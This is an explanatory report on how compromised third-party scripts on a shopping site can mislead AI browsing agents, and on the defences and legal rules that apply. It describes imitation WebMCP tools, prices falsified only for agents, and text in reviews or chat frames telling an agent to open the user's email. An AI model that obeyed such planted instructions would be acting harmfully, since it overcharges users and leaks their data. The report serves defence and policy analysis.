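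Chrome's advice makes asking the user the last safeguard, but the user may be unable to tell the shop's checkout tool from the chat script's imitation. The browser can display a tool's name and origin, and both tools could have the same ones. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* recommends logging every tool that a page registers, replaces or runs, which could help show afterwards which tools the agent called. To warn the user beforehand, the browser would need to identify which script registered the tool and whether the shop intended it to.

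## How can a website limit and check the scripts its agent visitors meet?

The headphone shop can restrict which scripts load, lock the contents of scripts that rarely change, and move others into frames. Browsers already support most of these controls, but a rule about where code comes from doesn't restrict what approved code does after someone compromises its supplier. The shop's most dependable protection is to run scripts from fewer suppliers on the pages where agents buy things.

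### Choosing which scripts may load

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a site's server sends with a page and the browser enforces. One rule, script-src, specifies which scripts the page may run. The shop can write it in several ways:

| Method | A script may run if | What a compromised chat supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Host list | It comes from a listed host | Send any code from that host |
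| Nonce | Its tag has a random value that the shop's server creates for each page load | Change the file the tag points to |
| Hash | Its contents match a fingerprint the shop has listed | Change only the data the script later fetches |
| strict-dynamic, with a nonce or hash | A script that is already trusted loads it | If its own script has a nonce, change it and load more code from anywhere |

W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* describes strict-dynamic, which lets a script that runs on the page load more scripts. This suits tag managers because the website doesn't have to list every supplier in advance, but it also means the website approves code from companies it may never have heard of.

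CSP works well against code the shop never chose to run, such as a script hidden in a customer's review. Another rule, connect-src, limits which servers the page's scripts may contact. If the chat script tried to send a customer's address to an unlisted server, the browser would block it. The script could still send the address to the chat company's server, which the shop has to allow and which the attacker may now control. Text that misleads an agent doesn't need a connection, because the agent reads it from the page.

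HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, found CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Many of these policies don't restrict scripts. The two most common rules upgrade connections to https and control which other sites may put the page in a frame. Among policies with a script rule, about 20% use nonces and 10% use strict-dynamic, while 92% include unsafe-inline, which permits code written directly into the page's HTML. Browsers ignore unsafe-inline when the policy also has a nonce or hash, but so few of these policies have a nonce that most probably allow inline code.

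Suppliers' scripts are part of the reason sites keep unsafe-inline in their content security policies. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites an experiment by Steffens and colleagues, who found that 86% of sites could not have removed it because scripts on their pages added inline event handlers. A shop's chat widget can therefore prevent the shop from tightening its policy against other scripts.

### When an approved source changes hands

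A host list records a decision the shop made at one time about a company and its server. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) describes two ways that decision can go out of date. The supplier's domain may expire and someone else may register it, or the supplier may keep the domain but start sending different code. In both cases the address still matches the list, so the browser runs the script.

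In a campaign reported in 2022, attackers registered the expired domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014 and used it to serve code that stole card details. The attack affected more than 40 online shops that still loaded scripts from the domain. A content security policy (CSP) would not have protected a shop that still listed the domain as an allowed source.

### Fixing a script's contents

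Subresource Integrity (SRI) addresses this problem by checking that a script's contents have not changed. The shop puts a hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file's exact contents, in the tag that loads the script. The browser hashes the file it receives and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. According to W3C's *Subresource Integrity*, the aim is that compromising a third party should not automatically compromise every site that includes its scripts.

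HTTP Archive found Subresource Integrity (SRI) on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages. A page counts even if it protects only one file. Google's gstatic.com served about 35% of the protected scripts, and most of the rest came from services that host shared libraries, where each version of a file is supposed to stay the same.

Most suppliers' scripts change over time. So and colleagues cite a study that crawled tens of thousands of domains every day and found that only 11% of script addresses were static, and only 3% had static content. Suppose the shop pins Monday's version of the chat script and the chat company releases a small fix on Tuesday. The new file doesn't match the hash, so the browser blocks it and the chat widget disappears until someone updates the tag. A fix and an attack both change the hash, so the browser blocks both. Pinning is even less practical for a service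 like Polyfill.io, which sent different code to different browsers by design.

A matching hash also verifies only the script file. A pinned testing script may still fetch this week's headlines from its supplier, and the supplier can send anything.

The newer Integrity-Policy header lets a site require hashes throughout a page. As MDN's *Subresource Integrity* explains, the browser then blocks script files whose tags lack an integrity attribute. With SRI alone, a developer who forgets the attribute gets no protection and no warning. With the header, one script without a hash can break part of the page. MDN suggests starting with the report-only version, which records violations without blocking anything.

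Chrome, Firefox and Safari now all enforce the policy for scripts, according to *Integrity-Policy*, a page by CentralCSP, which sells tools for managing such headers. Support for report-only mode has been less consistent: compatibility data in Chromium's *Integrity Policy Report Only* listed support in Chrome from version 138, only console messages in Firefox 145, and no support in Safari.

Several other methods try to accommodate scripts that change:

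- **URL hashes.** The site approves the script's exact address, which is narrower than approving a whole host. Chrome for Developers' *Extending supported hashes in script-src* (2025) presents a trial of this for scripts that change often, starting with Chrome 141. The supplier can still put new code at the address.
- **Signatures.** The supplier signs each version with a secret key, and the browser checks the signature. This protects against someone who breaks into the server but doesn't have the key. It wouldn't protect against a new owner who acquired the key with the company, as might have happened at Polyfill.io. WebDX's *Signature-based resource integrity* lists support in Chrome and Edge since version 141, but not in Firefox or Safari.
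- **Self-hosting.** The shop copies the supplier's file to its own server and decides when to update it. A later compromise of the supplier doesn't reach the copy, but neither do the supplier's security fixes.

Self-hosting is the most useful of these measures today, at least for scripts that can run from a copy, because it works in every browser and doesn't need the supplier's cooperation. It is hard to measure how many sites do this. The shop still has to review each update, because a compromised version is just as dangerous on the shop's own server. The npm attack of 2025 got into sites through compromised versions like this.

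### Limiting what code can reach

If the shop can't pin a supplier's code, the strongest barrier it can use is a frame from another origin. The supplier can then change the code as often as it likes, but the code can't read or rewrite the page around the frame. The sandbox attribute adds restrictions, such as preventing the frame from sending the whole tab to another address.

HTTP Archive found the sandbox attribute on 22.7% of frames. Almost all of those frames were allowed to run scripts (98.5%) and to keep their normal origin (97.8%). The second permission, allow-same-origin, makes framed content part of the surrounding page's origin only if both come from the same origin, a condition that HTTP Archive's description omits. If the chat company serves the frame, the same-origin policy still separates it from the shop. If the shop serves the chat page from its own address and grants both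 permissions, the code inside can remove the sandbox. Self-hosting therefore weakens the protection that framing gives, unless the shop uses a separate host for the framed code.

Some agents read text in frames from other origins, as several did in the University of Washington tests. If a shop puts its chat widget in such a frame, a compromised chat company could still place an instruction there for these agents to read, but it could not change the shop's prices or swap its buttons.

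Permissions Policy controls access to browser features such as the camera, the microphone, location and, in Chrome, WebMCP tools. The shop can deny a feature to the whole page or to particular frames, but it can't deny a feature to the chat script while allowing it for its own script in the same document. HTTP Archive found the Permissions-Policy header on only 3.7% of mobile sites, although use had grown by almost 60% in a year. The policy does little to stop a script from misleading an agent with text, because it doesn't control whether scripts can write text.

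Trusted Types restricts the functions that turn text into HTML. On a page that enforces it, those functions accept only text that has passed through code the site has approved for the purpose. This prevents many accidents in which a script displays a customer's review and runs code hidden in it. According to web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026), all major browser engines now support Trusted Types.

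Few sites use Trusted Types. *10 years of watching the web*, by Report URI, a company that sells CSP reporting, found the setting in 318 of 170,057 policies (0.2%) in June 2026. HTTP Archive found one Trusted Types policy in 12% of the CSP headers it saw on mobile and couldn't explain why. That policy's reporting address refers to an Android service, so the figure is probably weak evidence of what site owners choose.

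Even full adoption of Trusted Types would not prevent the false price, because a script can replace "£95" with "£79" as plain text without creating any HTML. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) recommends combining Trusted Types with the Sanitizer API, which removes dangerous markup from a review but keeps the sentence that tells an agent to open the user's email. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) lists hostile instructions in ordinary language among the problems that web security has yet to solve.

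### Watching scripts after approval

Runtime monitoring looks for changes in what scripts do, such as contacting a new server or reading a form they previously ignored. The best-documented research design is LiMS, from So and colleagues, which checks scripts as pages request them:

1. The shop installs a service worker, a script that the browser keeps for the site and places between its pages and the network.
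2. When a page requests the chat script, the service worker asks the shop's server whether the script currently passes the shop's rules.
3. A separate program on the server tests the rules, for instance by opening the page in an automated browser and recording which other companies the script contacts.
4. If a rule fails, the service worker blocks the script for every visitor, and LiMS alerts the shop's staff.

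The rules can allow ordinary updates. One rule blocks recently registered domains, which would have blocked the revived analytics service. Another blocks a script that starts contacting a new third party. In simulated deployments on 450 domains, LiMS added hundreds of milliseconds to the first page load and almost nothing to later ones.

However, LiMS can miss an attack aimed at agents. Browsers don't let a service worker read files from other origins, so the worker can't detect whether the supplier sent an agent different code. The script might not identify the server's test browser as an agent, or might identify it as a security scanner. Separate tests could imitate different kinds of visitor, as So and colleagues suggest. They also state that LiMS isn't meant to stop a loaded script from hijacking the DOM.

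Commercial monitors such as cside's watch the script inside the page, where they can detect a changed price. But A/B testing scripts are designed to change prices and buttons, so to recognise the false £79, a monitor would need data on the real price or on which tests were planned. It would also need to identify the script that made the change. Drakonakis, Ioannidis and Polakis argue in *Dredging the River Styx* that failing to separate first-party from third-party scripts can severely undermine existing defences. cside's article on agents doesn't report how many attacks its monitoring catches, so the monitoring's value against this kind of deception is hard to judge.

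### A checkout page with six third-party scripts

Suppose the shop's checkout page runs six suppliers' scripts, all directly in the page. The shop could deal with them as follows:

| Script | Job | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag manager | Loads other suppliers' code | Remove | It lets staff add code without a software review |
| Analytics tag | Counts orders | Remove | The shop's server already has a record of every order |
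| A/B testing script | Tries out layouts | Remove | It exists to change what visitors read |
| Card form | Takes the payment | Frame | The payment company needs the card number and the page doesn't |
| Chat widget | Answers questions | Frame | It can answer questions without reading the page |
| Postcode finder | Fills in the address | Pin | It has to write in the shop's own form, and it changes only a few times a year |

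The shop writes the two frame tags itself instead of loading the suppliers' scripts to create them. This works only if the suppliers offer pages that the shop can embed directly. For the postcode finder, a developer reviews one version, copies it to the shop's server and puts its hash in the script tag. The shop's own script files need hashes too, and the script tags need the crossorigin attribute to satisfy Integrity-Policy.

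The server then sends these headers with the page:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; script-src 'self';
  style-src 'self'; img-src 'self';
  connect-src 'self' postcodes.example;
  frame-src pay.example chat.example;
  form-action 'self'; base-uri 'none'; frame-ancestors 'none'
Integrity-Policy: blocked-destinations=(script)
Permissions-Policy: camera=(), microphone=(), geolocation=(), tools=()
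```

Each header goes on a single line when the server sends it. The first header blocks everything that its later rules don't allow. It allows scripts only from the shop's server, and lets them contact only that server and the postcode company. Only the payment and chat companies may appear in frames, and no other page may put the checkout in a frame. The second header blocks any script file without a hash, and the third switches off browser features that the checkout doesn't use.

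Before these changes, six suppliers could alter code running with the page's full authority, and the tag manager could let in more. Afterwards none of them can do so without the shop installing a new file. The remaining risks are smaller but real:

- A compromised chat company could show an instruction in its frame, and some agents would read it. Loading the frame only when a visitor asks for help would keep it away from most agents.
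- A compromised payment company could steal card numbers, as it could before.
- The postcode company could return hostile text in place of an address. The hash covers the code that displays the addresses but not the addresses.
- The reviewed version could contain something the developer missed, and so could the packages in the shop's own code.

The testing script still runs on the product page, where it can show the £95 headphones at £79. But it can't run at the checkout, so the agent sees £95 before paying. An agent that checks the total against the user's £80 limit would then stop.

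This protection is weaker if both pages share an origin, because the testing script on the product page could fetch the checkout page and display an altered copy, or place the order without the agent. Giving the checkout its own subdomain makes it a separate origin that the script can't read. The script could still send the agent to an imitation checkout, but the address would be wrong, and an agent's harness can check an address more reliably than a price.

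### Deciding who may add a script

The headers will last only as long as the shop's staff maintain them. The first marketing campaign that needs a new tag will create pressure to loosen the policy, so someone needs the authority to refuse.

An inventory makes that possible. specification.website's *third party scripts* recommends recording what each third party does, who owns it, what data it receives and why the business keeps it, and removing any that cannot be accounted for in this way. NHIMG adds that the list should include scripts loaded through tag managers and by other scripts. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby, 2026) found third-party scripts on 92.7% of popular global sites, with a median of 75 scripts but only four domains. Most shops would therefore have only a few owners to identify, which may make the work easier than it sounds.

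One person opening the page in one office won't find every script. Chouaki and colleagues visited the same sites from machines in five countries, and nearly a quarter of the third-party scripts on global sites differed by country. A CSP in report-only mode gives a fuller picture, because visitors' browsers report each script that the proposed policy would have blocked.

Tag managers need the closest control. The shop can require a named person to approve each change, and treat a new tag as it would treat new code from its own programmers. Both NHIMG and common sense favour keeping unneeded suppliers off login, checkout and account-recovery pages. For agents, the shop should add any other page where a click commits the user, such as one that renews a subscription. (Payment-card rules already require some of these controls.)

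### Comparing what people and agents receive

A shop can test whether its scripts treat agents differently by visiting its own pages both as an agent and as a human visitor. The test should compare the live DOM, the screenshots, the scripts that loaded and any tools the page offers, as well as the server's responses. It should cover the whole purchase and check the displayed price at each step against the shop's records.

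The shop should test the "person" and the "agent" from the same network at about the same time, and repeat both visits several times to show how much the page varies anyway. Chouaki and colleagues compared ordinary connections with VPNs, which route traffic through another company's server, and found significant differences on 713 of 1,157 sites in at least one country. If the shop tests the "person" from its office and the "agent" from a cloud server, it may discover only that advertisers treat cloud servers differently.

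Chouaki and colleagues counted a difference only if it appeared in all three of their visits. That rule suits a survey because it removes random variation, but a security test that followed it would miss a script like the one from Polyfill.io, which acted on only some visits. The shop should therefore keep a record of differences that appear only once and investigate which script caused them. It should also use fresh browser profiles without administrators' cookies, so that a script can't recognise the shop's staff.

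A clean result shows that the tested agents got the same page on those visits. A script could still change the page for other agents or on later visits.

### Switching a supplier off

The shop needs a way to remove a supplier within minutes, including at night. If its pages use a host list, deleting the supplier from the CSP header blocks the script on every new page load, so nobody has to find and edit each tag. Pages that are already open keep running the old code. A script that the shop approved by nonce, or copied to its own server, needs a separate off switch.

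Staff should try this before an emergency, because they may hesitate to remove a chat script if the checkout stops working without it. Removal can otherwise be slow, as it was after the Polyfill.io takeover. LiMS would automatically block a script that fails a rule until somebody has looked at it. It would sometimes block a harmless update, which seems acceptable on a checkout page but perhaps not on a page of blog posts.

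### Public logs of web code

A proposal called Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT) would create a public record of the code that participating sites serve, which investigators could consult after an attack. Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, explains the design, which browser makers, Cloudflare and developers of encrypted messaging services are working on together:

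1. The site publishes a manifest, which lists the hashes of its files and specifies how strictly the browser should enforce them.
2. A public log records the manifest's hash. Independent organisations called witnesses check that nobody has altered or deleted earlier entries, and sign the result.
3. When someone visits, the site sends the manifest with proof that the log contains it.
4. The browser checks the proof and refuses to run scripts that the manifest doesn't cover.

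An attacker who took over a participating site might withdraw it from the scheme. Browsers would therefore carry a list of participating sites and could delay a site's withdrawal, perhaps by 24 hours.

The log would make it much harder to send one visitor special code in secret. But Rosenberg says that transparency doesn't detect malicious code or prevent its distribution. It lets someone find the code later and prove that the site served it. A logged script that is identical for everyone could still change the price when it recognises an agent. An auditor who read the script might notice the test for automated browsers, but wouldn't find the false text there if it arrived separately as data.

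WAICT also suits the headphone shop less well than the messaging services it was designed for. Every change to a supplier's script would need a new manifest, so the scripts that are hardest to pin with SRI would be just as hard to log. A shop that had already reduced its checkout to a few pinned files could adopt WAICT fairly easily.

A website can't do this yet for ordinary visitors. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced an early prototype, which it called "not a finished solution". Users have to turn it on in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version. In June 2026, Huigens (2026) pointed to draft specifications and the same experimental version. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT*, a related browser extension that checks sites' code against their publishers' public commitments, had 32 users.

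## Which rules already make websites answer for third-party scripts?

Card-payment rules and data protection law already make a shop answer for its suppliers' scripts. But these rules are meant to protect card numbers and personal data, so they mostly don't apply to a script that makes an agent buy the wrong thing without stealing anything. Consumer law comes closer to covering this case, as does European cybersecurity law for some kinds of site.

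### What the card industry requires

A shop that takes card payments has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which is an industry standard, not a law. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes it, and merchants' banks and the card networks check that shops comply.

Two requirements in the current version, 4.0.1, deal with scripts. The council introduced them in 2022 and gave merchants until 31 March 2025 to adopt them. Requirement 6.4.3 applies to every script that runs in a customer's browser on a payment page. The shop must:

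- have a method to confirm that each script is authorised;
- have a method to assure each script's integrity;
- keep an inventory of the scripts, with a written business or technical reason for each.

Requirement 11.6.1 covers unauthorised changes that get through anyway. The shop must have a mechanism that alerts staff to such changes in the page's scripts and security headers "as received by the consumer browser". It must run at least weekly, unless the shop's own risk analysis supports a different interval.

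These rules give shops a good deal of freedom. *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025), PCI SSC's guidance on both requirements, allows a shop to authorise a changed script after the change, as long as it does so as soon as possible. The guidance suggests content security policies and hashes but requires neither. The council also acknowledges that a malicious change could go unnoticed between checks. A compromised chat script could therefore run on a payment page for several days without the shop breaking either requirement.

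Payment-page scripts include scripts for advertising and product selection that never handle a card number. The payment page itself is defined much more narrowly, as the page with the card form and, if the form is in a payment company's frame, the page around the frame. When there is such a frame, the payment company is responsible for the scripts inside it and the shop for those outside it.

Product, search and booking pages, where an agent decides what to buy, are therefore usually out of scope. The main exception is a single-page application, a site that updates one page as the visitor moves around instead of loading new ones. Scripts from the product view stay in memory when the card form appears, so PCI SSC applies both requirements to every view that could affect the form. The headphone shop's A/B testing script would be in scope if the shop were a single-page application, but not if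 its product page and checkout loaded separately.

The guidance contradicts itself about shops that redirect customers to a payment company's site. One table makes the shop responsible for scripts on the page that does the redirecting, but a later passage exempts such pages.

### The exception for outsourced payments

Shops that outsource all their card handling can often report their compliance on a short form called Self-Assessment Questionnaire A (SAQ A). In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the council removed both script requirements from this form, as PCI SSC's *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (2025) explains. To use the form, a shop must now confirm instead that its site "is not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect its e-commerce systems.

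Read literally, that test is harder than the one it replaced, because hardly any shop could prove that it passes. A month later the council published a clarification, announced in PCI SSC's *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* (2025). A shop can either protect its page with techniques like those in the two requirements or get its payment company to confirm that the embedded form, installed as instructed, includes protection against script attacks. The test applies only to shops that embed a payment form, not to those that redirect or link to one, according to TrustedSec's *The Hidden Trap in the PCI DSS SAQ A Changes* (2025). A shop that can't pass it has to use a questionnaire with more than 100 additional requirements, according to usd's *PCI Council Released Update of SAQ A* (2025).

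Many small shops will presumably ask the payment company for confirmation. That confirmation covers the card form, so it doesn't show whether a script has changed the price displayed above the form. It is limited even for card theft, since PCI SSC warns that payment companies can't fully deal with skimming on websites they don't control.

### The chat script on Ticketmaster's payment page

The best-documented case of a regulator holding a site responsible for a supplier's script involved Ticketmaster UK. The company used a chat bot from Inbenta on many of its pages, including its payment page. The script loaded from Inbenta's server, where an attacker altered it to copy whatever customers typed, including names, card numbers and security codes.

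ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the history:

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February | The breach begins |
| 6 April | About 50 customers of Monzo, a bank, report fraud |
| 16 April | Monzo sends Ticketmaster evidence that its site is the source |
| 9 May | Ticketmaster tells a Twitter user that the suspicious code is "not a virus" but its help widget |
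| 8 June | Outside investigators report that they have scanned 117 terabytes of data and found no malware |
| 22 June | Barclaycard reports about 37,000 cases of known fraud |
| 23 June | Ticketmaster puts a card through its own payment page, watches the network traffic and finds the code |

Monzo's evidence was that a customer's purchase on Ticketmaster's site had failed because they entered the wrong expiry date, and someone later tried to use the same card with the same wrong date. Ticketmaster still took about nine weeks to test its own payment page. The investigators missed the code partly because their instructions at first covered only Windows systems, not scripts that run in customers' browsers.

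Ticketmaster warned 9.4 million customers in Europe, 1.5 million of them in the UK, that the breach might have affected them. Barclays estimated that around 60,000 cards were compromised.

### Why the regulator blamed the site

Ticketmaster blamed the criminals and argued that if anyone else was at fault, it was Inbenta. It said it had vetted Inbenta, whose contract promised software free of malware, and that Inbenta had given false assurances when asked about the chat bot. It also said that the chat bot had never been on its own systems, that the attack was novel, and that nobody could have expected Ticketmaster to foresee it.

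The ICO accepted that Inbenta had a contractual duty to keep its code free of malware, but held Ticketmaster responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It reasoned that Ticketmaster had chosen to put the chat bot on the payment page, even though customers could pay without it. The attacker could collect card details only because of that choice, and Ticketmaster could have removed the chat bot from the page at any time.

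The ICO also found that the risk was well known, citing twelve publications from 2014 onwards, including blog posts and an answer on a programmers' forum. The earliest warned that a clever attacker would send a bank's own staff the original script and give a malicious one only to chosen customers. A script could now use a very similar method to show altered pages only to agents.

The ICO also didn't accept a contract as a substitute for technical controls. It thought Ticketmaster should have used hashes, or been able to show why it couldn't and what alternatives it had considered, such as a frame. Ticketmaster replied that hashes were unworkable for code that changes, but it didn't know how often Inbenta changed the chat bot.

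The most important part of the notice for agents is a more general duty under Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires a level of security appropriate to the risk. The ICO said this meant Ticketmaster had to ensure that only authorised changes were made to pages that processed personal data. The payment page was one example, so the duty covers more pages than the card industry's rules do. The ICO did not forbid third-party scripts, but it expected each organisation to assess the risk of its own scripts and put suitable controls in place.

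### The penalty and the appeal

The ICO proposed a penalty of £1.5 million, then reduced it to £1.25 million in November 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on Ticketmaster's business. The penalty covered only the last four weeks of the breach, because the GDPR did not apply until 25 May 2018.

Ticketmaster appealed, denying any breach of the GDPR and repeating that the attack on Inbenta was unforeseeable, according to the First-tier Tribunal's *Ticketmaster UK Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2021). Meanwhile, 795 customers were suing Ticketmaster in the High Court, and Ticketmaster was suing Inbenta, which had counterclaimed. In April 2021 the tribunal put the appeal on hold until after the High Court's judgment. Hunton's *Ticketmaster Appeal of ICO Fine Stayed by UK Tribunal Until 2023* (2021) predicted a wait of more than two years.

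The judgment never came because Ticketmaster settled. It settled with more than 1,000 claimants in February 2022 without accepting liability (Clark, 2022, *Ticketmaster settles UK data breach class action lawsuit*), and with Inbenta by April (Clark, 2022, *Ticketmaster settles with contractor Inbenta in UK data-breach case*). It then dropped the appeal and paid the penalty, according to the trade publication DecisionMarketing (*Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine*).

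As a result, no court ruled on the ICO's reasoning. The notice is good evidence of what the regulator expects of a website, but it doesn't bind a court. A shop with better records than Ticketmaster's, or one that acted on the first warning, might do better in a dispute.

### What a site shares with its suppliers

Criminals had altered the script in Ticketmaster's case, but an earlier case at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) involved a script that worked as its maker intended. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook as soon as the page opened, even if they didn't click it and had no Facebook account.

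In CJEU's *Fashion ID GmbH* (2019), the court held that the shop could be a joint controller with Facebook. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and has the main duties under data protection law. Fashion ID couldn't influence what Facebook did with the data, but it had made the collection possible by embedding the button. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019), the shop did this to get publicity on Facebook, so the collection served both companies' interests. The shop therefore had to tell visitors about the collection and get their consent where the law required it.

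The judgment has three important limits. It makes a site a joint controller only for operations whose purposes and means it helps to determine, which here meant collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, and not what Facebook did afterwards. Joint controllers don't necessarily share responsibility equally. The court also left open whether a site might owe compensation under national law for the later stages. (It was interpreting a 1995 directive, but the GDPR, which replaced the directive, defines a controller in much the same way.)

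When an agent opens the headphone shop's page in its user's logged-in session, the analytics tag may collect data about that user. The shop probably shares responsibility for that collection, just as it would if the user had opened the page. The ruling helps less if an attacker takes over the tag, because the shop has no part in deciding the attacker's purposes and so is probably not a joint controller of the theft. Its responsibility would instead come from its duty to secure its pages, as in Ticketmaster's case.

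### European cybersecurity law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for makers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. The duties to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, and most others begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover most websites. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026 means that a website that only presents information is generally not a product under the Act. Neither is an application that people use only through a browser. Downloaded apps and browser extensions are products because they run on the user's device. The Act therefore seems more likely to apply to the maker of a browser agent than to an online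 shop the agent visits.

If a shop sells through its own phone app, the servers behind the app may count as part of that product under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. A supplier's script is harder to classify because it runs on the visitor's device, but only as part of a website, and the visitor never installs it. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the Act also covers software components that a company puts on the market separately, and a chat company might be doing that when it supplies its script to shops.

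NIS2, an EU directive that member states had to write into national law by October 2024, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors. These organisations must manage the risks to their systems, including risks from their direct suppliers. The list includes banks, airlines and online marketplaces, but not a shop that sells only its own headphones.

For the organisations it covers, NIS2 fits the problem of a misled agent better than data protection law does. Its definition of an incident includes events that compromise a service's integrity, even if no one takes personal data. If a testing script showed agents false fares on an airline's booking page, the airline could hardly argue that its service was intact. However, NIS2 requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures and does not make an organisation liable for every successful attack.

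### A script that steals nothing

The false £79 price and the emails copied into the shop's delivery notes show where the gap is. The table gives the likely position under each set of rules, inferred from their wording because they contain nothing specific about agents.

| Rule | False price | Copied emails |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Only by accident, on a payment page | Only by accident, on a payment page |
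| GDPR security duty | Probably not | Probably |
| *Fashion ID* | No | Probably not, if an attacker controls the script |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not, for a website | Probably not, for a website |
| NIS2 | Possibly, in a listed sector | Possibly, in a listed sector |
| Consumer law | Probably the closest fit | Possibly |

PCI DSS could help unintentionally because its controls apply to scripts regardless of what they do. If the testing script were on the payment page and its supplier's file changed, the shop's monitoring should raise an alert even if the new code changed only a price. But the agent reads the price on the product page, which is usually outside the standard's scope. The monitoring could also miss a script that targets only agents or fetches the false price as data.

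The GDPR is hard to apply to the false price because the price of headphones isn't personal data. The order arguably is, since it records what a particular customer bought, and Article 32 mentions the risk of "alteration". That argument would be fairly strong if a script changed the order form after the agent had filled it in. It is weak for the false price, because the shop accurately recorded that the agent ordered those headphones and that they cost £95.

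The emails are personal data, and a script that reads them from a box on the shop's page does what the altered chat bot did on Ticketmaster's page. The shop could object that it never asked for the emails and that the agent should not have supplied them, but it would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack. The ICO expected Ticketmaster to know about risks described in blog posts and on a forum, and researchers and security companies have now published many warnings about scripts and agents. However, those warnings rest mostly on laboratory tests, and a regulator might reasonably expect less of a small shop than of Ticketmaster.

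Consumer law can apply even when no data is stolen. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading information about a product's price, among other things. Such laws are meant to prevent practices like showing a price of £79 on a page and then charging £95.

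They are harder to apply when only an agent saw the false price. Both laws test a statement by its likely effect on a consumer, so a court would have to treat misleading the agent as misleading the person it was buying for. That seems sensible, since people would otherwise lose protection by delegating their shopping. Another difficulty is that the shop didn't write the false price and may not have known about it. In the US, a regulator might argue instead that the shop's failure to control its scripts was unfair. The regulator would need to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that other benefits didn't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission has used that test against companies with poor data security, and an appeals court confirmed its power to do so in 2015, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham.

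Even where a rule applies, somebody has to notice the problem, and under the existing rules customers and banks help to do this. PCI SSC describes a kind of skimming in which a false form takes the customer's card details, shows an error and makes the customer enter them again. Shops often discover it quickly because customers complain, but an agent might just fill in the form twice. In the Ticketmaster case, banks traced the fraud by comparing where the stolen cards had been used. When an agent buys the wrong headphones, the bank has no fraud to trace, because the card isn't stolen and the payment goes to a real shop.

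## Who bears the loss when a script misleads an agent?

A penalty against the shop wouldn't refund the user who set an £80 limit and paid £119. Under the contracts and card rules in use at the end of 2026, that user will often bear the loss at first and have to recover the money from someone else. They are most likely to recover it from the shop, since the false price was on its page and it received the money. Compensation is harder to get for losses outside the shop, such as copied emails, although the agent's provider had a better chance than the shop of preventing them.

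### Five parties to one purchase

The attacker who took over the shop's A/B testing script earned a commission on the protection plan that the agent added by mistake. The commission payments might help identify them, but the user can't count on that.

In the UK and the EU, a user can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery and get the money back without proving anything. This right helps only users who notice the overcharge in time, and it doesn't cover some things agents buy, such as flights. A user who can't cancel has to show that somebody else should pay.

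| Party | What it could have prevented | What it could have known | Its usual position under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The overpayment, by approving the total on a screen the script can't alter | The true total, but only from the card statement afterwards | Accepts the terms of the agent's provider and the card issuer |
| Agent provider | The redirected click, by checking the page again; the overpayment, by getting the total from the shop's server | That scripts can mislead agents, but not that this one had changed | Disclaims responsibility for what other companies sell |
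| Website | The whole attack, by keeping the script off its shopping pages | The true price, and which suppliers it uses | Sells to the user, and has a separate contract with the script vendor |
| Script vendor | The break-in to its own systems | That someone had altered its file | Makes promises to the shop, not to the user |
| Payment firm | Any payment above a limit the user had registered | The amount and the seller, but not what the page showed | Sets the rules for disputed payments |

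Agent providers use contracts to limit their risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes terms that disclaim responsibility for sales between users and merchants. If a disclaimer puts every loss on the user, a court may find it unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, and refuse to enforce it.

A script vendor's promises mainly help the shop. A clause like the one in Inbenta's contract with Ticketmaster can help a shop recover what it has paid out, but it doesn't give customers a contract with the vendor.

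Who bears the loss also depends on bargaining power. According to *The chargeback form has no box for this*, a newsletter from the technology vendor TinyFish, large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of agents' mistakes onto the agent platform, while small ones usually can't. The headphone shop may therefore bear more of the risk than an airline would.

### Disputing the card payment

A cardholder can ask the card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. The outcome depends largely on whether the cardholder authorised the payment. In the United States, Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards limit the liability of consumers who give the bank adequate notice (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The Next AI Frontier*, 2025).

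Those limits may not help someone who gave an agent the card. CBA, a trade group of mostly large banks, warns that consumers who give another person their card or its credentials may be liable for payments they never intended. But Chargeflow (2026), which sells chargeback services, reports that regulators haven't yet applied this test of authority to AI agents, and that no US, EU or UK law in force deals specifically with purchases by agents. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would let consumers set how freely agents may buy.

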